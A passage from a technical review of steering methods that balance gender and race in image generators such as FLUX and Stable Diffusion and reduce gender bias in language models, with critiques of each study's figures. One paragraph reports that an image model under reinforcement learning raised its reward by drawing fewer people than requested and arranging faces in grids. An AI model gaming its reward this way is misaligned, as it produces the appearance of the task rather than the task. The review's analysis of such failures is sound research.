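Embedding Arithmetic also preserved the occupation better than Concept Algebra or DebiasVL. For mechanics on FLUX, the coherence score fell from 0.64 to 0.61 with the gender vectors, to 0.55 with Concept Algebra and to 0.52 with DebiasVL (the paper's text gives 0.55 for DebiasVL). Steering race and gender together raised nurses' racial entropy from 0.21 to 0.80, but their gender entropy was only 0.68, compared with 0.95 when steering gender alone.

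The comparison has two weaknesses. Sambandham and Schön present all four occupations as new to the method, but "mechanic" is one of the ten they used to compute the vectors. They also had to adapt both competing methods to models they were not designed for, and those methods might do better with more tuning.

### Steering the starting noise

An earlier experiment left the text vectors alone and changed the noise. López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Directions*, had SDXL generate 50 pictures of men and 50 of women and saved each one halfway through its 50 denoising steps. They then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points. The steering vector d is the direction that crosses this boundary from the men's side to the women's:

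new starting noise = starting noise + ω · d

Here ω is the steering strength, which they set to 10. They find the direction using 100 pictures and one classifier, then apply it with one addition.

López Olmos and colleagues pushed every picture of a "doctor" toward "female", and the share of women rose from 0% to 52%. That 52% is how often the push worked. If they had pushed each picture toward "female" or "male" at random, about a quarter of the doctors would have been women. The shift was much smaller for other occupations, at 8 percentage points for firefighters, 3 for engineers and 2 for librarians. The researchers expect larger shifts from better-chosen directions.

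The likely problem is that the starting noise has little influence when the prompt has a strong default. In Sambandham and Schön's test, 100 different starting points on FLUX all led to a female nurse. A small change to the noise produces another starting point of the same kind, while a large change takes the noise outside the range the network has learned to handle. López Olmos and colleagues did find that too large an ω distorts the pictures.

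They also combined their method with DebiasVL on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For doctors, the combination shifted the pictures 29 points toward women, compared with 14 for DebiasVL alone. For firefighters, it did slightly worse than DebiasVL alone (4 points against 6), though with 100 pictures that difference could be chance.

### Steering selected attention layers

The denoising network contains many attention layers. In self-attention layers, each part of the picture receives information from the other parts, and in cross-attention layers, it receives information from the words of the prompt. Most earlier work, including that of Li and colleagues, steered the cross-attention layers or the middle of the network.

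*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-attention matters more when the prompt names no gender. The gender must then come from the noise. One part of the noise may push the image toward long hair and another toward a beard, and self-attention would turn these conflicting cues into one consistent person.

To find the best layers, they generated pictures of people with Stable Diffusion 1.5, saved the vectors at every layer and step, and used a classifier to label the gender of the person in each finished picture. They trained a small classifier on each layer's vectors to predict that label. The more accurate this small classifier was, the more clearly the layer separated men from women. They kept the four best self-attention layers, all in or just after the middle of the network. Each small classifier is a list of weights, one per number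 in the vector, and these weights also serve as the steering vector.

The program adds this vector with an α of 10 for men or −10 for women. This reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.087, or roughly from 90:10 to 56:44. Steering the cross-attention layers in the same blocks reduced it only to 0.365, or about 76:24. Zaleska and colleagues choose the direction at random once per batch of pictures, which makes the result noisier than choosing it for each picture would. With batches of ten, chance alone would produce a discrepancy of about 0.08 in the 500 pictures they made per prompt.

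Image quality fell only slightly. The FID, which measures how far a set of pictures is from real photographs of faces, rose from 120 to 122 (lower is better). In the same comparison, the fine-tuning method of Shen and colleagues reached a discrepancy of 0.050 but an FID of 161. Zaleska and colleagues say that their method offers the best balance overall. For gender, however, the DiffLens method scored better on both discrepancy (0.046) and FID (113), and was only slightly worse at matching the prompt.

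They also ran a small test on FLUX with ten layers. Steering toward women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39% to 95%, so choosing between the two directions at random would produce an almost even split. But the model was not far from even without steering, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method would work for nurses.

### Evidence from cross-attention

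A later method casts doubt on the idea that self-attention is the best place to steer. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, steer every cross-attention layer at every denoising step, with vectors computed from contrasting prompts. For each picture, the program works as follows:

1. At the first step, it checks how strongly the vectors already point toward "male" or "female". If the signal is as strong as it usually is for a prompt like "a male nurse", the program assumes that the user chose the gender and does nothing more.
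2. Otherwise it draws a gender at random.
3. It removes the part of each vector that lies along the male and female directions.
4. It adds the chosen direction, at the strength that prompts naming that gender typically produce.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 pictures for each of eight occupations, the average distance from an even split fell from 0.403 to 0.051, equivalent to a change from about 90:10 to 55:45. This is about as good as the self-attention result on the same model, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different prompts and classifiers. Steering cross-attention can clearly balance gender. Zaleska and colleagues may have got a weaker result with it because they steered only a few layers, or because they left the existing gender signal in place.

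An experiment by Gaintseva and colleagues supports the second explanation. When they only added the new direction, the average distance from an even split was 0.165. Removing the old signal before adding the new direction lowered it to 0.095, and including the check for gendered prompts lowered it further, to 0.051. The last improvement is odd, because the check should make no difference to neutral prompts. It is meant for prompts that state a gender. Without it, about 27% of the people in pictures meant to show men came out as women.

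EquiSteer also worked on SDXL, where the average distance fell from 0.381 to 0.075, and on SANA, where it fell from 0.473 to 0.097. Image quality hardly changed.

### Steering hub layers in newer models

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 process the words of the prompt and the parts of the picture in the same attention layers, where each can affect the other. They have no separate cross-attention layers. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers in these models that matter most for gender and race.

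Chen and colleagues ran the model twice from the same starting noise, with prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race. During the first 30% of the denoising, they copied the picture's vectors at one layer from the second run into the first. If the first picture then came out looking like the second, that layer had a strong influence on the attribute. They call such layers hubs. Four stood out in FLUX (layers 2, 18, 26 and 54), and they selected six in Stable Diffusion 3.

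FairFlow learns a steering vector for each hub layer by training on prompt pairs from 30 occupations. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the training minimises

L = L_hub + 0.2 · L_out + 0.01 · L_reg

L_hub is the distance between the steered vectors and those from the prompt with the target gender. L_out is the same distance for the network's output, and L_reg keeps the steering vectors short so that they don't also pick up differences in lighting or background. The program adds the steering vectors during the first 30% of image generation and rescales the result to its original length. The operator sets the gender mix by choosing how often to apply each direction.

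On 100 other occupations, the fairness score for gender rose from 0.084 to 0.600 on FLUX and from 0.113 to 0.597 on Stable Diffusion 3. With two genders, the score is twice the share of the less common one, so 0.6 means a 70:30 split. The real split is probably more even. Chen and colleagues generated only six pictures per occupation, and the very low starting scores suggest that they scored each occupation separately. If so, even a generator equally likely to produce either gender would average only about 0.69.

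Steering adds 0.056 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3. At the default strength, image quality fell slightly, from 0.749 to 0.739 on an automatic scale. A higher strength raised the fairness score only to 0.621 and lowered quality to 0.656.

The choice of layers matters, but less than the word "hub" implies. Steering randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3 still achieved about two thirds of the full gain, with a score of 0.430. Training the vectors seemed to matter more. When Chen and colleagues instead used the plain difference between the two runs, the score was 0.090, slightly worse than with no steering. Plain differences work well in Embedding Arithmetic, where each prompt has only one vector and the program averages over ten occupations. Inside the image network, a difference between two runs also reflects changes in pose and background. The plain vectors may also have been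 too weak, since image quality did not change at all.

Chen and colleagues argue that steering only the text misses bias that forms inside the image network. They show that in Stable Diffusion 3 the vectors for a neutral prompt drift toward the stereotyped gender during denoising, as the emerging picture influences the text. Steering only the picture's vectors reversed that drift. But Sambandham and Schön reached an almost even gender split for three of four occupations on FLUX by changing only the CLIP vector, so text steering can still work despite bias inside the network, at least on that model. It may be less reliable on the Stable Diffusion 3 family. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a rival method that adds gender to the prompt's vectors scored 0.486 on FLUX but only 0.300 on Stable Diffusion 3, and Embedding Arithmetic had its weakest result on version 3.5.

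### The methods side by side

The table converts the results to the share of the more common gender, where 50% is an even split. For Latent Directions it gives the share of women instead.

| Method | What it changes | Where the vectors come from | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Arithmetic | CLIP vector of the prompt | Differences between prompts, averaged over ten occupations | FLUX: 89–100% to 50–63%; Stable Diffusion 3.5: 99–100% to 56–92% | Occupation disappears above α = 3 |
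| Latent Directions | Starting noise | Classifier trained on 100 half-finished pictures | SDXL doctors: 0% to 52% women, with every picture pushed toward "female" | Little effect on other occupations; distortion at high strength |
| Zaleska and colleagues | Four self-attention layers | Classifiers trained on each layer's vectors | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 90% to 56% | About 3,000 pictures to train the classifiers |
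| EquiSteer | All cross-attention layers | Contrasting prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 90% to 55%; SDXL: 88% to 58%; SANA: 97% to 60% | A separate vector for every layer and step |
| FairFlow | Four to six hub layers | Training on prompt pairs | FLUX: 96% to 70%; Stable Diffusion 3: 94% to 70% (probably understated) | Training for each model; lower quality at high strength |

The rows are not a ranking, because the occupations, classifiers and numbers of pictures differ. Embedding Arithmetic has the best single results and is the easiest to apply, but Sambandham and Schön report figures for only a handful of occupations, while Chen and colleagues tested 100.

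The methods also steer at different times. Zaleska and colleagues wait until after the first 15 steps, because their classifiers cannot reliably detect gender in earlier vectors. FairFlow stops steering after the first 30% of the process. Both can work, since a gender that a classifier cannot yet detect may still be easy to change.

A simpler alternative is to add "male" or "female" to the prompt at random. EquiSteer's results suggest that this would have produced an almost perfectly even split on Stable Diffusion 1.5, leaving steering little room to improve the balance. When the prompt named a gender, over 99% of the people in the pictures had it, and nearly all of those pictures came from the unsteered model because the program had detected the gendered prompt. Steering can still offer adjustable strength, and it can work without a list of occupations or a language model to rewrite the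 prompt.

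## Experiments that steer each person separately

A method that picks one gender for the whole picture steers everyone in "a group of nurses" toward that gender. Across many pictures, the numbers of men and women can be equal even though each picture shows only men or only women. Sambandham and Schön predicted this in their paper on Embedding Arithmetic, using "a team of doctors" as the example, and suggested adding control over which parts of the picture the method steers.

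Drawing a gender for each person gives the same even total but mixes the pictures. If every push works, the share of pictures with both genders is

1 − 2^(1−k)

for k people, which is 50% for two people, 75% for three and 87.5% for four. With one draw per picture, it is zero.

In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to stop steering from altering people's surroundings. When earlier methods changed the race of a "successful man with his house", they also changed the house, which looked run-down for some races. The researchers trained small add-on networks with outlines of the people in the training pictures and penalised any effect outside those outlines. But their program still picks one gender or race for the whole picture, so everyone in a group would be steered toward the same one.

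### How Spatially Gated Steering works

In a later paper, Sambandham and Schön introduced a method that gives each person a separate target. On FLUX, Spatially Gated Steering works as follows:

1. The program starts denoising as usual.
2. At step 4 of 21, it reads the network's attention maps, which record how strongly each of 1,024 patches of the picture draws on every other patch. A small detection network uses these maps to outline each person. The outline is a mask, a grid with 1 where the person is and 0 elsewhere.
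3. The program draws a random target for each person from eight combinations of two genders and four races.
4. For the next six steps, it runs the image network once with the ordinary prompt and once more for each person, with the vector for that person's target added to the CLIP encoding of the prompt.
5. It adds each person's change only inside that person's mask.
6. It finishes the picture with the ordinary prompt.

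In symbols, the fourth and fifth steps are

v_final = v_base + λ · Σ M_i ⊙ (v_i − v_base)

Here v_base is the network's output for the ordinary prompt, v_i is its output with the vector for person i, and M_i is that person's mask. The sign ⊙ means multiplying patch by patch. The difference in brackets is the change the vector makes, and the mask sets it to zero outside that person's region. With λ = 1, each person's region would match the steered output exactly. Sambandham and Schön use a steering strength α of 2 and λ = 4, which makes the change four times as large.

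The detection network was trained on 1,440 FLUX pictures of two to five people, with each person outlined by the segmentation program SAM2. The image network needs no retraining.

The method has to find people before it can steer them, which limits how early steering can begin. The detection network works best around step 4, but the gender of some people may already be settled by then. When Sambandham and Schön started at step 2, the share of people with their target gender rose only from 76% to 78%. The masks were less reliable that early, so changes spilled into the background and the pictures looked worse.

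### Thirty occupations and two to four people

The benchmark combines 30 occupations, five prompt templates such as "a group of three lawyers", and groups of two, three and four people, with ten random starting points for each combination. Each method therefore generates 4,500 pictures on each of two models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Sambandham and Schön measure within-image diversity by the entropy of the eight race and gender combinations in one picture. They scale it so that 1 means everyone belongs to a different combination and 0 means everyone belongs to the same one. They measure aggregate balance with the deviation ratio, which they calculate separately for gender and race.

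| Model | Method | Within-image diversity | Deviation ratio, race | Deviation ratio, gender | Gender split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | None | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 | 80:20 |
| FLUX | Embedding Arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 | 72:28 |
| FLUX | Spatially Gated Steering | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 | 75:25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 | 68:32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Embedding Arithmetic | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 | 65:35 |
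| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Spatially Gated Steering | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 | 62:38 |

Embedding Arithmetic made the totals more even on both models, but it also made the people within each picture more alike than they were without steering. On FLUX, steering too strongly could explain part of this loss of diversity, because the pictures also matched their prompts much less well (the CLIP score fell from 0.321 to 0.236). On Stable Diffusion 3.5, diversity fell by about as much even though the match to the prompt hardly changed, so the loss seems to come from the shared vector.

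Steering each person separately raised diversity in all 30 occupations on FLUX. The overall score was 0.794. Even perfect steering would average only about 0.85 on this mix of group sizes, because random draws sometimes give two people the same combination.

### Gender apart from race

A picture of three men of three different races gets a perfect diversity score, so the score can rise a lot while the gender balance stays the same. This happened for some jobs. For CEOs on FLUX, steering raised the diversity score from 0.385 to 0.793, but the gender deviation ratio was 0.987 both before and after, which is a split of 149 to 1 between the genders.

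Across all jobs on FLUX, per-person steering reduced the deviation ratio by 60% for race but only 17% for gender. One gender still made up three quarters of the count, and Embedding Arithmetic came slightly closer to an even split. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, per-person steering reduced the ratio for gender by 37%, but the initial skew was smaller.

The totals understate the improvement a little, because jobs with mostly women cancel out jobs with mostly men. The average FLUX ratio across jobs fell from 0.71 to 0.53, equivalent to a change in the gender split from about 86:14 to 77:23. The split moved closer to even in 24 of the 30 jobs. The ratio for cooks fell from 0.893 to 0.267, and the ratio for cashiers from 0.440 to 0.040. The ratio rose in five jobs, including lawyers (0.840 to 0.880) and cleaners (0.360 to 0.520).

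Sambandham and Schön suggest that the results for gender are uneven because the sample for each job was small. That could explain the result for lawyers but not the one for CEOs, because with 150 pictures, chance would rarely move the ratio for a balanced job above 0.16.

The paper reports counting every face, which would be about 450 people per job. But each of the 60 gender ratios it gives for individual jobs matches a whole-number count out of 150, the number of pictures per job. The ratios therefore seem to be based on one gender label per picture. If that label is the majority gender, it exaggerates the skew in mixed groups and makes Spatially Gated Steering look worse than it is.

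Another of their experiments suggests that the true split between men and women on FLUX may be nearer 69:31 than 75:25. In 445 pictures of two to four people, 81% of the people had their target gender. Half the targets were male, so even if every failure turned an intended woman into a man, men would make up 50% + 19% = 69%. However, this smaller set could also have been easier.

Either way, a substantial skew remains, and stronger steering does not seem to remove it. When Sambandham and Schön raised λ from 3 to 7, the share of people with their target race rose from 64% to 76%, but the share with their target gender stayed between 73% and 76%. Raising α above 2 did not improve the gender result either.

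Timing is one possible reason for the remaining skew, since stronger steering cannot do much once a person's gender is settled. Another is that the program steers race and gender together, which also weakened the effect on gender when Embedding Arithmetic steered images of one nurse on FLUX. Running the benchmark with gender vectors alone would show how much of the skew comes from steering both, but Sambandham and Schön do not report such a test.

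### What raters saw, and the computing time

Sambandham and Schön also had people compare pairs of pictures of the same scene, one from Spatially Gated Steering and one from another method. Raters completed 65 sessions without knowing which method made which picture. The table gives the share of judgments that favoured Spatially Gated Steering, with ties counted as half.

| Compared with | More diverse | Better match to the prompt | Preferred overall |
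|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 88.5% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 90.5% | 89.4% | 75.6% |

Raters clearly noticed the added diversity, and their answers about it agreed well (0.73 out of 1). They saw no clear loss in how well the pictures matched the prompt. But the question asked about "diversity in race and gender" together, so a rater could fairly choose a picture of three men of different races. The automatic score has the same weakness. Raters also judged one pair at a time, so they could not notice that nearly all the CEOs were men.

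The extra diversity takes extra time, because every person needs six more runs of the network:

runs per picture = 21 + 6k

Generating a picture without steering took 7.8 seconds on an Nvidia A6000 chip. Spatially Gated Steering took 12.3 seconds for a picture of two people, 14.6 for three and 16.8 for four. Embedding Arithmetic took 7.9 seconds regardless of the number of people.

### The same conflict in retraining

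Variety within pictures can also increase without balance across them. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, retrained two versions of FLUX that tended to repeat the same face within a group. Their method, DisCo, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and training reinforces those with the highest scores. DisCo measures how similar the faces are but does not measure gender.

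In one test, the model was rewarded only for differences between the faces in the same picture. The share of pictures with no repeated face rose from 45.8% to 78.6%. But the number of distinct faces across all the pictures, divided by the number of people requested, stayed at about 51%, because the model repeated faces less often within a picture but reused them in other pictures. A second reward, for pictures that added variety to the whole set, raised that ratio to 72.5%.

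The model also learned to increase its reward without producing better groups, by drawing fewer people than the prompt specified and arranging faces in unnatural grids. Borse and colleagues added rewards for the correct number of people and for picture quality to prevent this.

In pictures of two people, full gender diversity within each picture would guarantee equal numbers of men and women overall, because every picture would show one man and one woman. That guarantee disappears when diversity is measured across eight combinations of race and gender. Every picture could show a white man and an Asian man, and the set would get the maximum score for within-image diversity without including any women.

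### Limits of the comparison

Sambandham and Schön also tested three other methods that steer the whole picture: RespoDiff, FairImagen and one by Li and colleagues. On FLUX, none of the three changed diversity or gender balance much. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, FairImagen reduced the gender ratio from 0.367 to 0.293, while the other two raised it to about 0.46.

These results are weak evidence against the three methods, because their inventors designed them for older networks and Sambandham and Schön had to rebuild them. Their first version of RespoDiff steered every block of the network and produced incoherent pictures, so they restricted it to one block, as they did with the method by Li and colleagues. FairFlow, which steers four selected layers of FLUX, greatly improved gender balance in pictures of one person. It might do the same for groups, although its shared target would still make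 everyone in a picture alike.

The study did not compare its method with the simpler one of writing the random genders into the prompt, as in "two male nurses and one female nurse". Sambandham and Schön's check of gender classifiers shows that both generators follow prompts such as "three Black women" very reliably, but mixed groups are harder because a model can attach a description to the wrong person.

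Borse and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about prompts. Asking FLUX for "diverse faces" lowered its share of pictures without repeated faces from 47.8% to 41.7%, while stating each person's ethnicity raised it to 56.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the same changes raised the share from 41.5% to 70.8% and 78.3%, respectively. A general request for diversity therefore seems unlikely to be enough on FLUX, and stating a gender for each person might work better.

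Spatially Gated Steering also becomes less accurate as groups grow. In the set of 445 pictures, the share of people with their target gender was 90% in pairs, 81% in groups of three and 72% in groups of four. To test whether better masks would help, Sambandham and Schön took them from a finished, unsteered version of each picture. With these masks, the shares were 85%, 78% and 76%. Poor masks therefore explain only a small part of the failures in groups of four and none of those in smaller groups.

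The program steers even prompts that specify a gender, so someone who asks for "four male doctors" may get two women. Sambandham and Schön suggest adding a program that reads the prompt and switches off the steering where the user has made a choice. EquiSteer's check for gendered prompts might serve the same purpose.

### People in different roles

Every prompt in the benchmark names a single job, so Sambandham and Schön did not test pairs of contrasting roles, such as a CEO and an assistant. Wan and Chang found the strongest stereotypes in such pairs, and a good result for an image of three nurses is weak evidence that steering would also work for these pairs.

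Random targets should work in principle. If the program picks a gender at random for the CEO and separately for the assistant, the four possible pairs are equally likely, and the expected stereotype score is zero. Half the pictures would show two people of the same gender. A user who wants one man and one woman in every picture could instead have the program choose at random which of them is the CEO. Sambandham and Schön's method allows this because users can override the random targets.

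Failed pushes would bring some of the stereotype back. Suppose that a push toward the stereotype always works, but a push against it works in only a share s of cases. The stereotype score is then

100 · (1 − s)

For pairs with the same job, 90% of people had their target gender in one test and 75% in another. If all the failures matched the stereotype, s would be 79% in the first test and 50% in the second, giving scores of 21 and 50. DALL-E 3 scored 47 on occupations without steering. These worst-case estimates apply accuracies from same-job pairs to contrasting roles, but they show that 75% accuracy may not be enough for those roles.

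Steering could also change which person gets which role. At step 4 the program can locate the two people but can't determine which of them will become the CEO. If it turns the figure on the left into a woman, the network might make her the assistant and draw the man as the CEO. Prompts that state where each person is, as Wan and Chang's do, would make this less likely, but a test should still check for it.

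Steering the word for each role removes the need to match each person to a mask. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) modifies the sequence of CLIP vectors, which has at least one vector for each word. In a prompt about a woman standing next to a man, adding an "older" direction to the vector for "woman" makes mainly her look older. This takes no extra computing time. The paper's experiments test control of attributes such as age, but not the balance of genders over many pictures.

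*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) applies a similar idea to social bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For a word such as "doctor", the method calculates which change to the word's vector would make the cross-attention layers respond as they do to "female doctor". It averages this change over several prompts and adds the result to the chosen word's vector at every denoising step. In a prompt with a CEO and an assistant, a user could push the two words' vectors in different directions. Lee and Kim illustrate this kind of control with example pictures, from which readers can't tell how often it works.

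Unlike masks, word-based steering can't steer people separately when they share a word. Changing the vector for "nurses" in "three nurses" would push all three people the same way. Even when each person has a separate word, the image network sometimes applies one person's attributes to another.

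## Experiments that steer gender in language models

Researchers have also steered gender in language models, mostly with methods developed for those models rather than borrowed from image generation. Their results therefore show whether steering can reduce gender bias in text at all, which it must do before any image method can transfer.

### What gender bias looks like in text

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, so they can measure some kinds of gender bias without generating any text. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a surgeon assures a patient that "__ would do the best possible job". The model can fill the gap with "she", "he" or a neutral pronoun, and the bias score is

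s = P(she) − P(he)

If the three probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20%, the score is −0.6. A score of zero can mean that "she" and "he" are equally likely, or that the model always picks the neutral pronoun.

Bias also appears in the jobs a model assigns to people. Cyberey and colleagues gave a model a person's first name and a workplace, such as a hospital or the tech industry, and asked for the person's job. They then compared the job titles for women's and men's names.

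Multiple-choice questions test whether a model fills the gaps in a story with a stereotype. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model is asked which one was the secretary. The story doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is "Not enough information". Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, chose the woman.

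In text, it can be enough to weaken the gender signal until the model favours neither gender. An image generator can't stay neutral in this way, because a picture of a secretary has to show a particular person. Many image methods therefore choose a gender at random for each picture.

### Where the steering vector goes

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the vector:

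h(next layer) = h + update

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A steering vector added to it at layer 25 becomes part of the input to every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

As with images, the usual steering vector is a difference between averages, here of the residual stream at one layer for two contrasting sets of sentences. Cyberey and colleagues refined this method so that nobody has to label the sentences:

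1. A prompt asks which gender a sentence describes and ends with words such as "The gender mentioned is", so the next token is probably a gender word.
2. The program adds up the probabilities of female words, such as "she" and "woman", and subtracts those of male words. This gives each sentence a score s between −1 and 1.
3. Sentences with a score above 0.05 form the female group and those below −0.05 the male group. The rest are neutral.
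4. The program subtracts the neutral group's average vector from the others, then averages each gendered group, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores.
5. It scales both averages to length 1 and subtracts the male one from the female one.
6. It does this for every layer and keeps the vector that best separates female from male in a new set of sentences.

With h̄ for the neutral average, the female average in step 4 is

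v_female = Σ s · (h − h̄) / Σ s

The sentences came from a dataset that ChatGPT generated using words associated with one gender. The best layers were mostly in the last third of each model.

To correct a bias, the program changes each vector according to how much gender it already contains:

h′ = h + α · proj(h)

Here proj(h) is the part of h that lies along the gender vector. A steering strength α of −1 removes that part, and −2 reverses it. Because the correction scales with proj(h), it is large for strongly gendered sentences and almost zero for neutral ones, and its direction doesn't have to be set in advance.

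### How well the gender vector works

Cyberey and colleagues tested eight models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows the root mean square of s over 1,600 new sentences. This value is 0 if female and male words are equally likely after every sentence, and 1 if one gender always gets all the probability.

| Model | No steering | Plain difference of averages | Weighted vector |
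|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

On average, the weighted vector lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.18, while the plain difference lowered it to 0.28. The plain difference barely changed the score on Llama-3.1-8B, and even the weighted vector cut the score by only about half on that model and on OLMo-2-7B.

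However, this test measures control over gender words more than bias. The researchers replaced words such as "she" with neutral terms in only half of the dataset. If a sentence states that the person is a woman, "female" is the correct answer, not a stereotype. Mistral-Nemo-12B could reach 0.02 only if it stopped giving correct answers for those sentences too.

### From one task to another

A more useful test is whether a vector from these sentences also reduces bias on other tasks. Cyberey and colleagues report such a test for one model, Qwen-1.8B, the smallest of the eight.

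When the model predicted missing pronouns, its bias correlated strongly (0.82) with each sentence's position along the gender vector. But most sentences lay on the female side of zero, including many where the model preferred "he". Removing the gender component therefore corrected the male-biased sentences too little. Raising the strength to −1.5 did not help, because zero on the vector did not match the point where the model had no gender preference.

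The researchers then averaged the vectors of a third of the pronoun sentences and used that average as the new zero point. After this change, a strength of −1.5 brought more sentences close to zero bias. A strength of −2 reversed the original pattern, so that formerly male-biased sentences were now biased toward women. The direction therefore carried over to the new task, but the zero point had to be reset, which takes example sentences from the new task but no labels.

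For jobs, the largest gaps between women's and men's names were for software engineer and product manager in technology, and for nurse and doctor in healthcare. Steering, again with a new zero point, narrowed most of the largest gaps. It also made "healthcare professional" relatively more common for men's names. Because the researchers looked at the titles with the largest gaps, some of the narrowing could be due to chance. They plot the results for both tasks but don't give an average reduction to compare with other methods.

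### Auditing decisions with a gender vector

The same team later used gender vectors to find bias instead of correcting it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, had models judge 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. The standard audit changes the word "male" to "female" in an applicant's profile and checks whether the prediction changes. Their method instead leaves the gender out of the profile and changes it inside the model:

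h′ = h − (gender part of h) + α · v

The program first moves each profile to a neutral point, then steers it to a range of positions from masculine (α = −1) to feminine (α = 1). The bias score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions, or how many percentage points the predicted rate of bad credit changes as α rises by 1. A negative score in the table means the model predicts bad credit less often for women.

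| Model | Changing the gender word | Adding strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Llama-3.1-8B appeared nearly unbiased when the researchers changed the gender word, but steering indicated a clear advantage for women. To check whether this advantage was real, they added first names to the profiles and did not steer. With the most strongly gendered names, the gap was almost as large as with steering. For Fin-Llama3-8B, a model trained on financial text, both names and steering indicated an advantage for women, while changing the gender word indicated an advantage for men.

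The names are good evidence for the direction of the bias but weaker evidence for its size. When the researchers included all names that belong to one gender at least 90% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B's gap shrank from 4.26 points to 1.26. The most one-sided names may also suggest an applicant's age or ethnicity. The scales also differ, because changing a word compares women with men, while the steering score measures only the change from neutral to feminine. A second gender vector, from a different dataset, showed bias in the same direction for all four models, but Ministral-8B's score was −0.93 instead of −2.36.

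The audit also tested for side effects by measuring how much of the variation in predictions came from factors such as credit history and length of employment. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed them by up to 0.07. On this task, the vector altered gender without much effect on how the models used the rest of the profile.

In university admissions and medical exam questions, most models showed a difference of less than one percentage point, which makes it less likely that steering creates the appearance of bias everywhere. The credit results show that a vector made from ChatGPT's sentences can affect decisions in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so carry-over is not limited to Qwen-1.8B. The audit did not test whether the vector could correct those decisions.

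### Steering only when a detector finds bias

Applying a correction to every answer can damage answers that had nothing wrong with them. To avoid this, FairSteer runs a simple classifier on the residual stream at one middle layer, and adds a steering vector at that layer only if the classifier detects a sign of bias.

Li and colleagues computed FairSteer's vector from 110 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same question, but one ends with the stereotyped answer and the other with "Not enough information" or a similar reply. The questions came from BBQ, a collection of 58,492 multiple-choice questions that cover nine kinds of bias, including gender, age and religion, and two combinations of these kinds. Each question comes with a short story, which sometimes contains the answer and sometimes leaves it open.

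| Model | Correct with no steering | Steering always on | Steering when the detector finds bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3% | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.7% | 55.5% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

The detector improved accuracy on all six models, while constant steering reduced it on three. The paper gives identical results for constant steering on the two Vicuna models, so one set of results may be a copying error. Constant steering reduced the preference for stereotyped answers, usually by at least as much as FairSteer. Its lower accuracy probably comes from questions whose answer is in the story, where a push toward "Not enough information" leads the model to a wrong answer.

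Li and colleagues found that vectors from different kinds of bias were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.90, and concluded that the models represent fairness in the same way across these biases. But every pair used to compute the vectors contrasts choosing a person with declining to choose, whether the question concerns gender or religion. The vectors may therefore represent declining to choose rather than fairness, which would also explain their similarity.

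Li and colleagues also trained the detector on most of the BBQ questions they later used for testing, which gave it an advantage. On UNQOVER, a separate set of questions that don't give enough information for an answer, FairSteer still raised accuracy on all six models, for example from 20.8% to 58.0% on Llama-3-8B. This shows that the method works beyond BBQ, but a vector that made models decline to choose would also do well on UNQOVER.

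A third test, CrowS-Pairs, has no such option. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. A model with no preference would favor the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. The six models started at 68% to 71%, and FairSteer lowered this by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.4 points. The main bias scores all combine gender with other kinds of bias, so they do not show how well FairSteer works for gender alone.

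### Effects on other biases

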